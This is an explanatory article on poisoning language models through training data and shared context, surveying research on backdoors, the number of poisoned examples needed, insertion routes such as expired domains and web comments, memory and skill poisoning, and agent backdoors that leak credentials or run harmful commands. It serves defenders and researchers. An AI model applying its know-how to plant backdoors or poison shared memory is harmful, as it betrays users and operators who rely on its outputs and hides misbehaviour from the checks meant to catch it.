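# Data poisoning of fine-tuning and shared context in language models: how one party's inputs can change another user's experience

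## How one party's input reaches another party's answers

One language model usually serves many people. Millions of strangers may use the same chatbot, and a company's staff may also share the documents, saved notes and chat history that their assistant reads before it answers. Anyone who can add to the material a model learns from or reads can therefore change the answers other people get.

Attackers can influence another user's answers in two ways. In data poisoning, they add chosen examples to the data a model learns from to change its later behaviour. In context poisoning, they plant text in stored material that a model will later read while serving someone else, or the same person at another time. Neither requires breaking into a system, since a thumbs-up on a model's response or an edit to a wiki page can be enough.

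### Weights and context

A model's answer depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, used to predict the next word from the text so far. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model is given when it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes the surrounding software adds. When an assistant appears to remember a conversation from last week, a program has usually saved part of that conversation and added it to the context.

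Much of the context comes from retrieval, in which software searches a document collection or the web and adds the best matches. Some comes from agent memory, the notes that an assistant saves in one session and reads in later ones. (An agent is a model that can also act, for example by sending mail or running code.) Shared context is stored material that a model reads for more than one user.

A model gets its weights in stages. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual order in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

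- Pretraining has the model guess the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch of guesses it nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the right word more likely.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it nudges the weights in the same way towards the answers in that set.
- Preference tuning nudges the weights towards answers that people rated higher and away from answers they rated lower, often with the help of a second model that has learned to predict the ratings.

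The training examples all adjust the same set of weights, so no weight is specific to one example. The finished model also has no record of who supplied each example.

Context has a different weakness because a model receives its instructions and data as a single text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. NIST compares this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

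### What counts as poisoning

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define data poisoning as deliberately adding crafted samples to a training set to manipulate the model. Attackers may want the model to perform worse overall or to give particular wrong answers. For example, an attacker might add incorrect treatment guidelines to the training examples for a medical assistant.

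A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular word, phrase, task or situation. Large networks are vulnerable to this kind of attack because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they have the capacity to memorise a few odd examples without doing noticeably worse on ordinary ones. An operator who tests a backdoored model on ordinary questions may therefore see nothing wrong.

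The word "poisoning" implies intent, but an outdated wiki page can mislead a colleague through the same mechanism. Whoever investigates a bad answer will often have to work out whether the misleading input was deliberate.

Researchers score these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. When an attack has two steps, this overall rate can differ from the success rate once the first step has worked. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which planted text had to get into an assistant's memory and then cause a harmful action in a later session. With the model Qwen3-235B, the text got into memory in 24 of 36 cases and caused the action at least once afterwards in 19 of those 24. The attack therefore succeeded in 53 per cent of all cases, but in 79 per cent of those where the text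 got into memory. The higher figure is more relevant to a defender who has already found a suspicious note in a memory file.

Prompt injection, which overlaps with context poisoning, occurs when a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to compare some CVs, and one contains a hidden line telling it to rank that candidate top. The recruiter gets a bad ranking, but the line is not carried into later sessions. If the assistant also saves a note that this candidate's agency is especially reliable, however, later sessions will load the note, and the injection becomes context poisoning. Xu and colleagues found that the effect of such planted text did not steadily decline over five later sessions, as one would expect when each session starts from the same unchanged memory file.

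"Prompt injection" describes how text acts on a model, while "context poisoning" describes where the text was placed. Many poisoned documents contain a false fact and no instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how long they last: one call to the model, one session, many sessions through memory, or as long as the weights or training data carry them. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed, up to April 2026, tested attacks that cross from one session to another. Xu and colleagues built their benchmark to test these attacks.

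Misuse differs from poisoning in that a user who talks a model into helping with something its operator forbids is both the attacker and the person who gets the answer. But poisoning can enable misuse. NIST describes backdoors in which a chosen word or phrase lifts a model's restrictions for anyone who types it, and an attacker can plant such a backdoor through the human feedback used in preference tuning.

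### The routes

The table below lists six routes. Web text, fine-tuning data from outside sources, and user feedback change the model's weights, while the other three enter its context. A skill, in the fourth row, is a saved set of instructions that an assistant loads for a certain kind of task.

| Route | Who can write | Who later reads the result | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
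| Web text used in pretraining | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Every user of the model, and of models built on it | Potentially the life of the model | Retrain without the text, or change models |
| Outside fine-tuning data | Vendors, contractors, authors of public datasets | Everyone who uses the fine-tuned model | Until the operator replaces those weights | Remove the examples and fine-tune again from the earlier weights |
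| User ratings and conversations | Any user whose feedback the operator trains on | Everyone who uses the next version | From the next update onwards, and possibly through later ones | Go back to the weights saved before the update and retrain on checked feedback |
| Shared documents and skills | Anyone with edit or upload rights; for web search, any publisher | Users whose questions bring up the document or whose tasks load the skill | As long as the text stays in the collection | Delete it or restore an earlier version, then update the search index |
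| Agent memory | The user, and the author of any page, email or file the assistant reads | The same user later; other users too if they share the store | Until somebody deletes the note or it expires | Delete the note and anything derived from it |
| Group chats | Every member, and anyone whose text a member pastes in | Members who ask the assistant something afterwards | While the message stays in the history the model loads | Delete the message or start a new thread, and check the memory |

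More people can change web text than one might expect. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy lapsed domains and replace the old pages with new content. A web page can also affect a model in two ways, by shaping its weights during pretraining and by entering its context when the model searches the web.

Reusable skills deserve more suspicion than they usually get. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compares attacks hidden in a session's context, in memory and in skills, and finds skills the most vulnerable overall. A plausible reason is that a skill already consists of instructions, so a malicious one is harder to distinguish from the rest.

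For memory and documents, the number of people affected depends largely on how the operator has set up the store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, proposes the rule that a write to shared storage may keep or narrow the group of people it affects, but must never silently widen it. An assistant that turns a remark in a private chat into a note for the whole team breaks this rule even if nobody meant any harm. Cross-user poisoning is an attack in which one user's messages to a shared assistant change what it does for another user.

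### Why poisoned weights and poisoned context differ

Every question to a model runs through the same weights, so everyone who uses a poisoned model is exposed. With a backdoor, only people whose questions contain the trigger will see the bad behaviour, but nobody can tell in advance who they are. Stored text has a narrower reach. A false wiki entry about travel expenses doesn't affect a colleague who asks about holiday pay if the system doesn't retrieve that entry.

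Poison in the weights is also harder to find than poison in stored context. Before training, the operator can read the poisoned documents, but NIST warns that picking them out of a large collection may be very difficult, and in experiments 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. After training, the operator can't read the poison as text in the weights, and has to rely on watching the model's behaviour or on research methods for inspecting its internals. Stored context remains readable, so if the software kept a log, an investigator can list the documents and notes loaded in the session that produced a bad answer and go through them.

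Reversing a wiki edit takes a minute, but removing the effects of poisoned data from a trained model is harder. Exact unlearning, as NIST calls it, means retraining without the offending data, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor, since NIST cites work in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and even additional safety training.

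Poisoned context can be as serious a problem as poisoned training data. Planted text can work as soon as an assistant loads it, whereas a poisoned training example has no effect until the next training run. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes contaminated text spreading between agents through messages and shared files. Deleting the original may therefore leave copies behind, and it can't recall an email the assistant has already sent.

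Poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned shared context also need separate defences. Chu argues, with a formal proof, that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. How well the theorem applies in practice depends on how cleanly the layers separate, but a filter on training data clearly won't catch an edit to a wiki that the model reads as context.

### The OWASP category

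Security teams are likely to meet context poisoning under the label ASI06, the entry for "Memory & Context Poisoning" in a list of the ten most serious risks for AI agents. OWASP (2025) published the list on December 9, 2025. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for such lists, which cover various kinds of software. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Their example was an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, and they stressed that the change in behaviour came long after the first interaction.

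In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes the category as covering attackers who poison retrieval stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge or trigger hidden behaviour across sessions or agents. Sotiropoulos adds that developers increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of retraining them. This moves the risks of fine-tuning from a controlled training process into a running system, where new material can arrive at any time.

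Hostile text can enter an assistant's memory during routine work. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by the entry's co-lead, describes a developer who downloads a software project and, at the suggestion of the coding assistant Claude Code, approves installing the packages it needs. Hostile text from the project then enters the assistant's memory and carries over to the developer's other projects. Cisco researchers reported the flaw, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, blocked this route by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions the assistant reads at the start.

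MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has a near-equivalent entry called *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. It covers instructions that an attacker gets a model to save to memory, and instructions that sit earlier in a thread the model rereads. The second case matters for group chats because it doesn't require a memory feature.

A different OWASP list, the one for applications built on language models, covers poisoned weights. Its 2026 edition has a category for data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents of prompt injection are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded damage. A company that fine-tunes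 its own assistant and gives it a memory needs both lists.

### A firm with every route open

Hollin Supplies is a fictional wholesaler of building materials with 500 staff. Its assistant answers questions about suppliers, contracts and expenses. An outside developer pretrained the model, and Hollin fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples of good answers, some written by staff and some bought from a data vendor. Every month, Hollin trains the assistant again on staff ratings of its answers. The assistant can search the company wiki, which also holds its skills. Its memory holds notes on individual employees and general notes that every session loads. It also takes part in a group channel that several departments use.

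One person can write what another will read in each of these places:

- The pretrained model: anyone who published on the web before the developer collected its text may have influenced answers to all 500 staff.
- The bought examples: the vendor's writers, whom nobody at Hollin has met, also reach all 500.
- The in-house examples: so does any employee who wrote some. Reading all 50,000 at one a minute would take a single reviewer about 21 working weeks.
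- The monthly ratings: an employee who rates forty answers a day has far more say in the next version than a colleague who never bothers.
- The wiki: whoever edits a supplier's page or a skill reaches everyone whose question or task brings it up.
- The memory: text from one person's session can become a general note in everybody's.
- The group channel: anything a member posts or pastes can shape the assistant's next reply to another member.

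False information can spread from one of these places to another. Suppose a buyer pastes a supplier's email into the group channel, and the email contains a false line about new bank details. The assistant saves the line as a general note. A week later, someone in accounts asks where to send a payment, gets the false details, and gives the answer a thumbs-up because it was quick and clear. At the end of the month, that rating goes into training. Deleting the note may then not be enough, because the assistant may have learned to give the false answer without it.

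## Estimating how many poisoned examples are enough

How much data an attacker must control depends on whether the poison's effect is determined by its share of the training data or by the number of poisoned examples. Researchers long assumed that the share mattered. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor.

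Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) could be enough. Estimating the number needed as a fixed percentage of the training data makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length.

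### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for matching data to model size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

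Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. They tried nothing between 100 and 250, so the smallest number that works may be well under 250.

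At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens on which the 600-million-parameter model was normally trained, and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used for the largest model. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share of the largest model's training data was more than twenty times smaller.

### Why the share matters so little

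A gradient step is the small change that training makes to a model's weights after each batch of examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Clean documents probably do little to undo those steps because they don't contain the trigger, so they carry no information about what should follow it.

They tested this idea on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Starting from a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 per cent) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack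 success rates, even though the overall share of poison ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when the researchers packed more poison into each batch. This fits the gradient-step explanation, since the same number of samples then produces fewer poisoned steps. But the number of steps needed also varies. In another test, four batches were enough when every sample in them was poisoned. On the open web, poison would be spread so thinly that nearly every poisoned document would get its own gradient step, so counting documents is a reasonable way to count poisoned steps.

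Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a certain name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts that didn't contain the name. The resulting copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

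Clarke and colleagues explain this by the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. If every training example contains the name, nothing in the data shows whether the German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The clean lists show that it doesn't go with the task. An operator who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. A minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary, however much clean data there is.

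### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They used datasets of between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. When a request contained a phrase that resembled the trigger, the model complied 7 per cent of the time.

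The clearest figures come from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest set but 0.09 per cent of the largest. In the equation they fitted to these runs, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same points, so the exact form shouldn't carry much weight.

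The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. The learning rate controls how far each gradient step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold, the number needed fell from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. Poison scattered through the Llama training set worked best, while the effect of poison placed entirely at the start mostly wore off during the clean examples that followed. A customer who supplies data to somebody else's training run usually controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the data.

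Some small experiments make poison look more powerful than it is. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model and a Llama model to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. About 100 of the 1,100 training alerts were malicious alerts from one user, deliberately labelled benign. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from that user in the test. When fine-tuned only on correct labels, however, Qwen3 dismissed 71 per cent of those alerts and Llama dismissed 20 per cent. The poison therefore raised the failure rate by 80 percentage points for Llama but only 29 for Qwen3.

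### Harder behaviour needs more poison

The 250-document figure is now cited well beyond its original setting. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, warns businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. That is accurate for making a model output gibberish, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more data, and two studies from 2026 suggest that it does.

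In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent to do its normal work while also sending the user's credentials to an attacker whenever a certain condition held. They did 161 training runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. As in the earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

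Near that threshold, whether an attack succeeded depended largely on chance. Four runs on the same mix of data, with different random seeds, had attack success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 per cent, although their training loss (the usual measure of how well a model fits its data) was almost identical. One failed attempt to reproduce an attack is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

An attacker can also use too much poison. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoored models misbehaved on more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests without the trigger, which makes them much easier to catch. When at least half the examples were clean, only 5 of 36 did.

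Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder attack. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then turned each model into an agent with clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, it failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500, the agent produced the command on at most 1.4 per cent of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each. When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts within 32 tries, and in about half of single tries.

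These counts aren't directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues planted documents averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens. But their 2,500 documents barely worked, despite holding slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250. Hu and colleagues also measured success after all the later training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured it during pretraining, so the extra training, rather than the harder task, may explain some of the gap. The low-count runs used only a single seed each.

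| Behaviour | Where the poison went in | Too little | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | Under 50 examples | 50 to 90 examples |
| Sending out credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Under 750 examples | Often about 1,000 examples |
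| Running an attacker's command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, with clean training afterwards | 2,500 documents | About 500,000 documents |

For Hollin Supplies, the fictional wholesaler with 50,000 fine-tuning examples, 90 poisoned examples would be 0.18 per cent of the set and 1,000 would be 2 per cent. One writer at the data vendor could plausibly produce either number. Buying more clean data from elsewhere would lower the percentages without making the firm much safer.

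### Whether larger models learn poison more easily

Most of the evidence on backdoors suggests that the same number of poisoned examples has a stronger effect on larger models. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned samples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on to the weights. With five poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 96 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 25 per cent on one with 1.5 billion, though the lower figure comes from a single run.

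Hu and colleagues also found a steep rise when they trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. The backdoor's success rate within 32 tries was 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. If larger models learn more from each example, this would also help explain why Souly and colleagues saw no drop in success when they increased model size and clean data together.

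Larger models are not always more susceptible to poisoning. In a second experiment in the 2023 work, the attackers wanted to make the model perform worse in general, and the 11-billion-parameter model was less affected than the smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) cites this result, although it concludes that larger models are more susceptible.

Planted opinions may also behave differently from backdoors. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text favouring one brand over a competitor, with no trigger. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, preference for the favoured brand rose by about 19 percentage points in both small and large models. Clean fine-tuning then cut the effect to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning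 examples involve general preferences often enough to correct them, but leave backdoors intact because their trigger never appears in those examples.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is harder to estimate for preference tuning. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, shows that attacks on preference data are feasible. But as Souly and colleagues point out, studies of poisoned fine-tuning and preference data often report only the percentage of data poisoned, so a defender can't tell from their results how many examples an attack would take.

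The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The trend for backdoors gives no reason to expect today's leading models to be harder to poison, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at their scale.

### What later training does to a backdoor

A backdoor planted during pretraining can harm users only if it survives the developer's later training. Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor weakened slowly. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to say why. In one run, the clean training also made the model stop reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident.

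Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much better. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost vanished from Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30 per cent. But they knew what the backdoor did, and a defender who doesn't would have to rely on general safety training, which may not cover it.

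Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived both fine-tuning and preference tuning, while backdoors that lifted a model's safety restrictions mostly did not. This may be because safety training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests but doesn't address gibberish. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, the command-running backdoor also hardly changed, at 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference tuning and 92.7 after reinforcement learning.

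Training on clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes models whose fine-tuning data contained less than 1 per cent poison. The backdoor was nearly dormant before reinforcement learning on clean tasks and became stronger afterwards. A test before the last stage of training could therefore miss a backdoor that will later affect users.

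### Getting text into the training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to publish it somewhere and hope that a developer collects it. Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (first released in 2023): buying expired web addresses that datasets still list, and editing Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Even rewriting all of it would not be enough for an attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the documents, while an attacker who needed only 250 documents would have a much easier task.

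Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web, where many sites let strangers post comments. They simulated the attack instead of posting anything, and estimated the chance of success at each stage:

- About 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 web pages they sampled had a comment section.
- On those pages, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived when software extracted the plain text.
- Of the pages that got this far, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for format, language and quality.

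Multiplying these gives about 0.13 per cent. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider within reach of automated posting. But most of those pages would have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,500 comments.

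But 250 poisoned comments aren't equivalent to 250 poisoned documents, because the comments are much shorter. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the original experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, this removed the gibberish type of poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. The estimates come from a single open filtering process, and companies with private ones may catch more or less poison.

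### Open attempts to poison the web

Some people are already openly trying to poison AI training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead the programs that collect training data to a nearly endless supply of bad text. According to an insider, much of this text is computer code with deliberate errors. The organisers say they want to damage AI systems because they see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity.

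The 250-document result says little about whether this can work, because the campaign aims to make models worse in general and not to plant a backdoor. For that kind of damage, the share of poison does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They found that

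Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

Halder and colleagues measured values of a that weren't whole numbers, although they prove that a is 2 whenever the error changes smoothly with the amount of poison. A well-trained model is near its minimum error, where a shift twice as large raises the error about four times as much. Their explanation for the measured values is that rare examples carry much of what a model learns. In their simplified model, a number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent a is q/(q + 2) if the model grows in step with its data, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. With q = 3, ten times as much poison would do about 4 times the damage in the first case and 22 times in the second.

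Whatever the exponent, a campaign of this kind has to grow with the training set. Even 0.1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token set would be 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and all of them would have to get past the filters. Landymore noted that nobody knew how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could remove the material.

No one appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a trained model. Outsiders would find the effect hard to measure because they would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the poisoned text. A developer could make that comparison but might have little reason to publish the result.

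AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that discusses data poisoning and had 46,000 followers by August 2026. It also reports that misinformation groups once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on web pages when someone asks a question, so this was most likely context poisoning, which can take far fewer than 250 documents.

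## Vetting fine-tuning data from outside

Most companies don't write all their own fine-tuning examples. They buy some from vendors, download others from public sites such as Hugging Face, and often have another model write the rest. A company that buys poisoned examples will train on them directly, but it can inspect the data first. How much inspection helps depends on what the poisoned examples look like.

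### Trigger phrases and one-task bias

The crudest way to poison fine-tuning data is to add wrongly labeled examples that all contain the same phrase. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* demonstrated this in 2023 for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with a good answer. The researchers used ten datasets of about 500 examples each and spread the poison over five of them. Each poisoned example was a negative text that mentioned a chosen name and was labeled "positive".

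As few as 100 such examples, or about 2 per cent of the data, taught the models to treat the name as a sign of approval. With more poisoned examples, models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all negative texts containing the name. None of the 13 test tasks, which included spotting hate speech and insults, appeared in the training data.

Anyone who read those examples would notice the wrong labels, so the researchers also tried texts that really were positive. They picked ones that mentioned the name often and that a model was likely to misread as negative. The attack still worked, and a reader has no reason to reject a correctly labelled example.

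A dialect can act as a trigger, just as a phrase can. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with responses full of racist stereotypes. They mixed 200 of these pairs with about 4,000 clean examples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its toxicity score rose from 5.3 to 35.1 on prompts in that dialect, and from 0.8 to 4.5 on the same prompts in standard American English. The people harmed are those who write in the dialect. Results were erratic with fewer poisoned examples, and with 40 the model scored lower than the clean one.

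Poisoned data can also bias a model's output on a single task without a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on the mixture. The poisoned examples asked for a poem with a given title, and each poem mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a country. Across 16 versions of the attack, the models mentioned it in an average of 39 per cent of new poems. The most effective version reached 91.5 per cent on one model.

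On unrelated tasks, the models mentioned the chosen item less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Their scores on three standard benchmarks changed by only about one percentage point, so a company that checked nothing else would see no problem. The attack was weaker on two story-writing tasks, averaging 22 and 12 per cent. Sun and colleagues tested only open-ended writing, and a comparison of cement suppliers might be harder to bias than a poem.

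In one version, the poisoned poems could mention any year from a list of 56. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, and 82 per cent of those had never appeared in the examples. So searching the training data for the odd word in a bad answer would often turn up nothing.

### Altered reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies often train them to do this on public datasets that pair each question with worked steps and a final answer. The most popular dataset listed in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) has about 76,000 downloads a month.

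Chaudhari and colleagues altered only some of the reasoning in the training data, leaving the questions and correct answers unchanged. In one of their examples, changes to the reasoning in organic chemistry problems bias a model's recommendations about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on subjects absent from the training data. Checking the final answers wouldn't catch this attack, because those answers are all correct.

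The poisoned datasets also raised scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10 to 15 per cent, presumably because each dataset consists mostly of sound reasoning. A company that chose its data by benchmark score would have a good reason to pick the poisoned set.

### Harmful actions by agents

Fine-tuning data for agents consists of traces, which record what the agent saw and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues added traces in which an agent saw a trigger and then sent private information to an outside server. In a simulated shop with 4,000 clean training examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced the leak in 1 per cent of test tasks, but 100 produced it in 97 per cent. On a web-browsing task with 45,000 clean examples and 454 poisoned ones, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

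The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, a trigger made of natural-looking text succeeded 98 per cent of the time, while one made of random characters of the same length succeeded only 8 per cent of the time. A search for strange strings is therefore likely to miss the more effective attacks.

The trigger can be the project an agent is working on. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained models to repair security flaws correctly, but to add one harmless extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The models recognised the project from its file paths and coding style.

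A stricter test suggests that some agent backdoors need much more poisoned data. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents based on two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to run a harmful command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared in a file or a tool's output. The commands deleted the user's work, leaked what the user typed, or opened the computer to remote control. The researchers then tested the models on five well-known software projects that were not in the training data.

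With about 240 or fewer poisoned examples alongside 2,400 clean ones, the attack never succeeded on those projects. It succeeded 33 to 63 per cent of the time with about 600 poisoned examples, and 84 to 95 per cent of the time with about 1,200. On tasks like those in the training data, it succeeded at least 86 per cent of the time with 600.

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Success |
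|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a chosen item in poems (Sun and colleagues) | 10 | 1,000 | 39% on average, 91.5% at most |
| Leaking data in a simulated shop (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100 | 4,000 | 97% |
| Leaking data while browsing (Boisvert and colleagues) | 454 | 45,000 | 99% |
| Harmful commands in unfamiliar projects (Syros and colleagues) | About 600 | About 3,000 | 33–63% |
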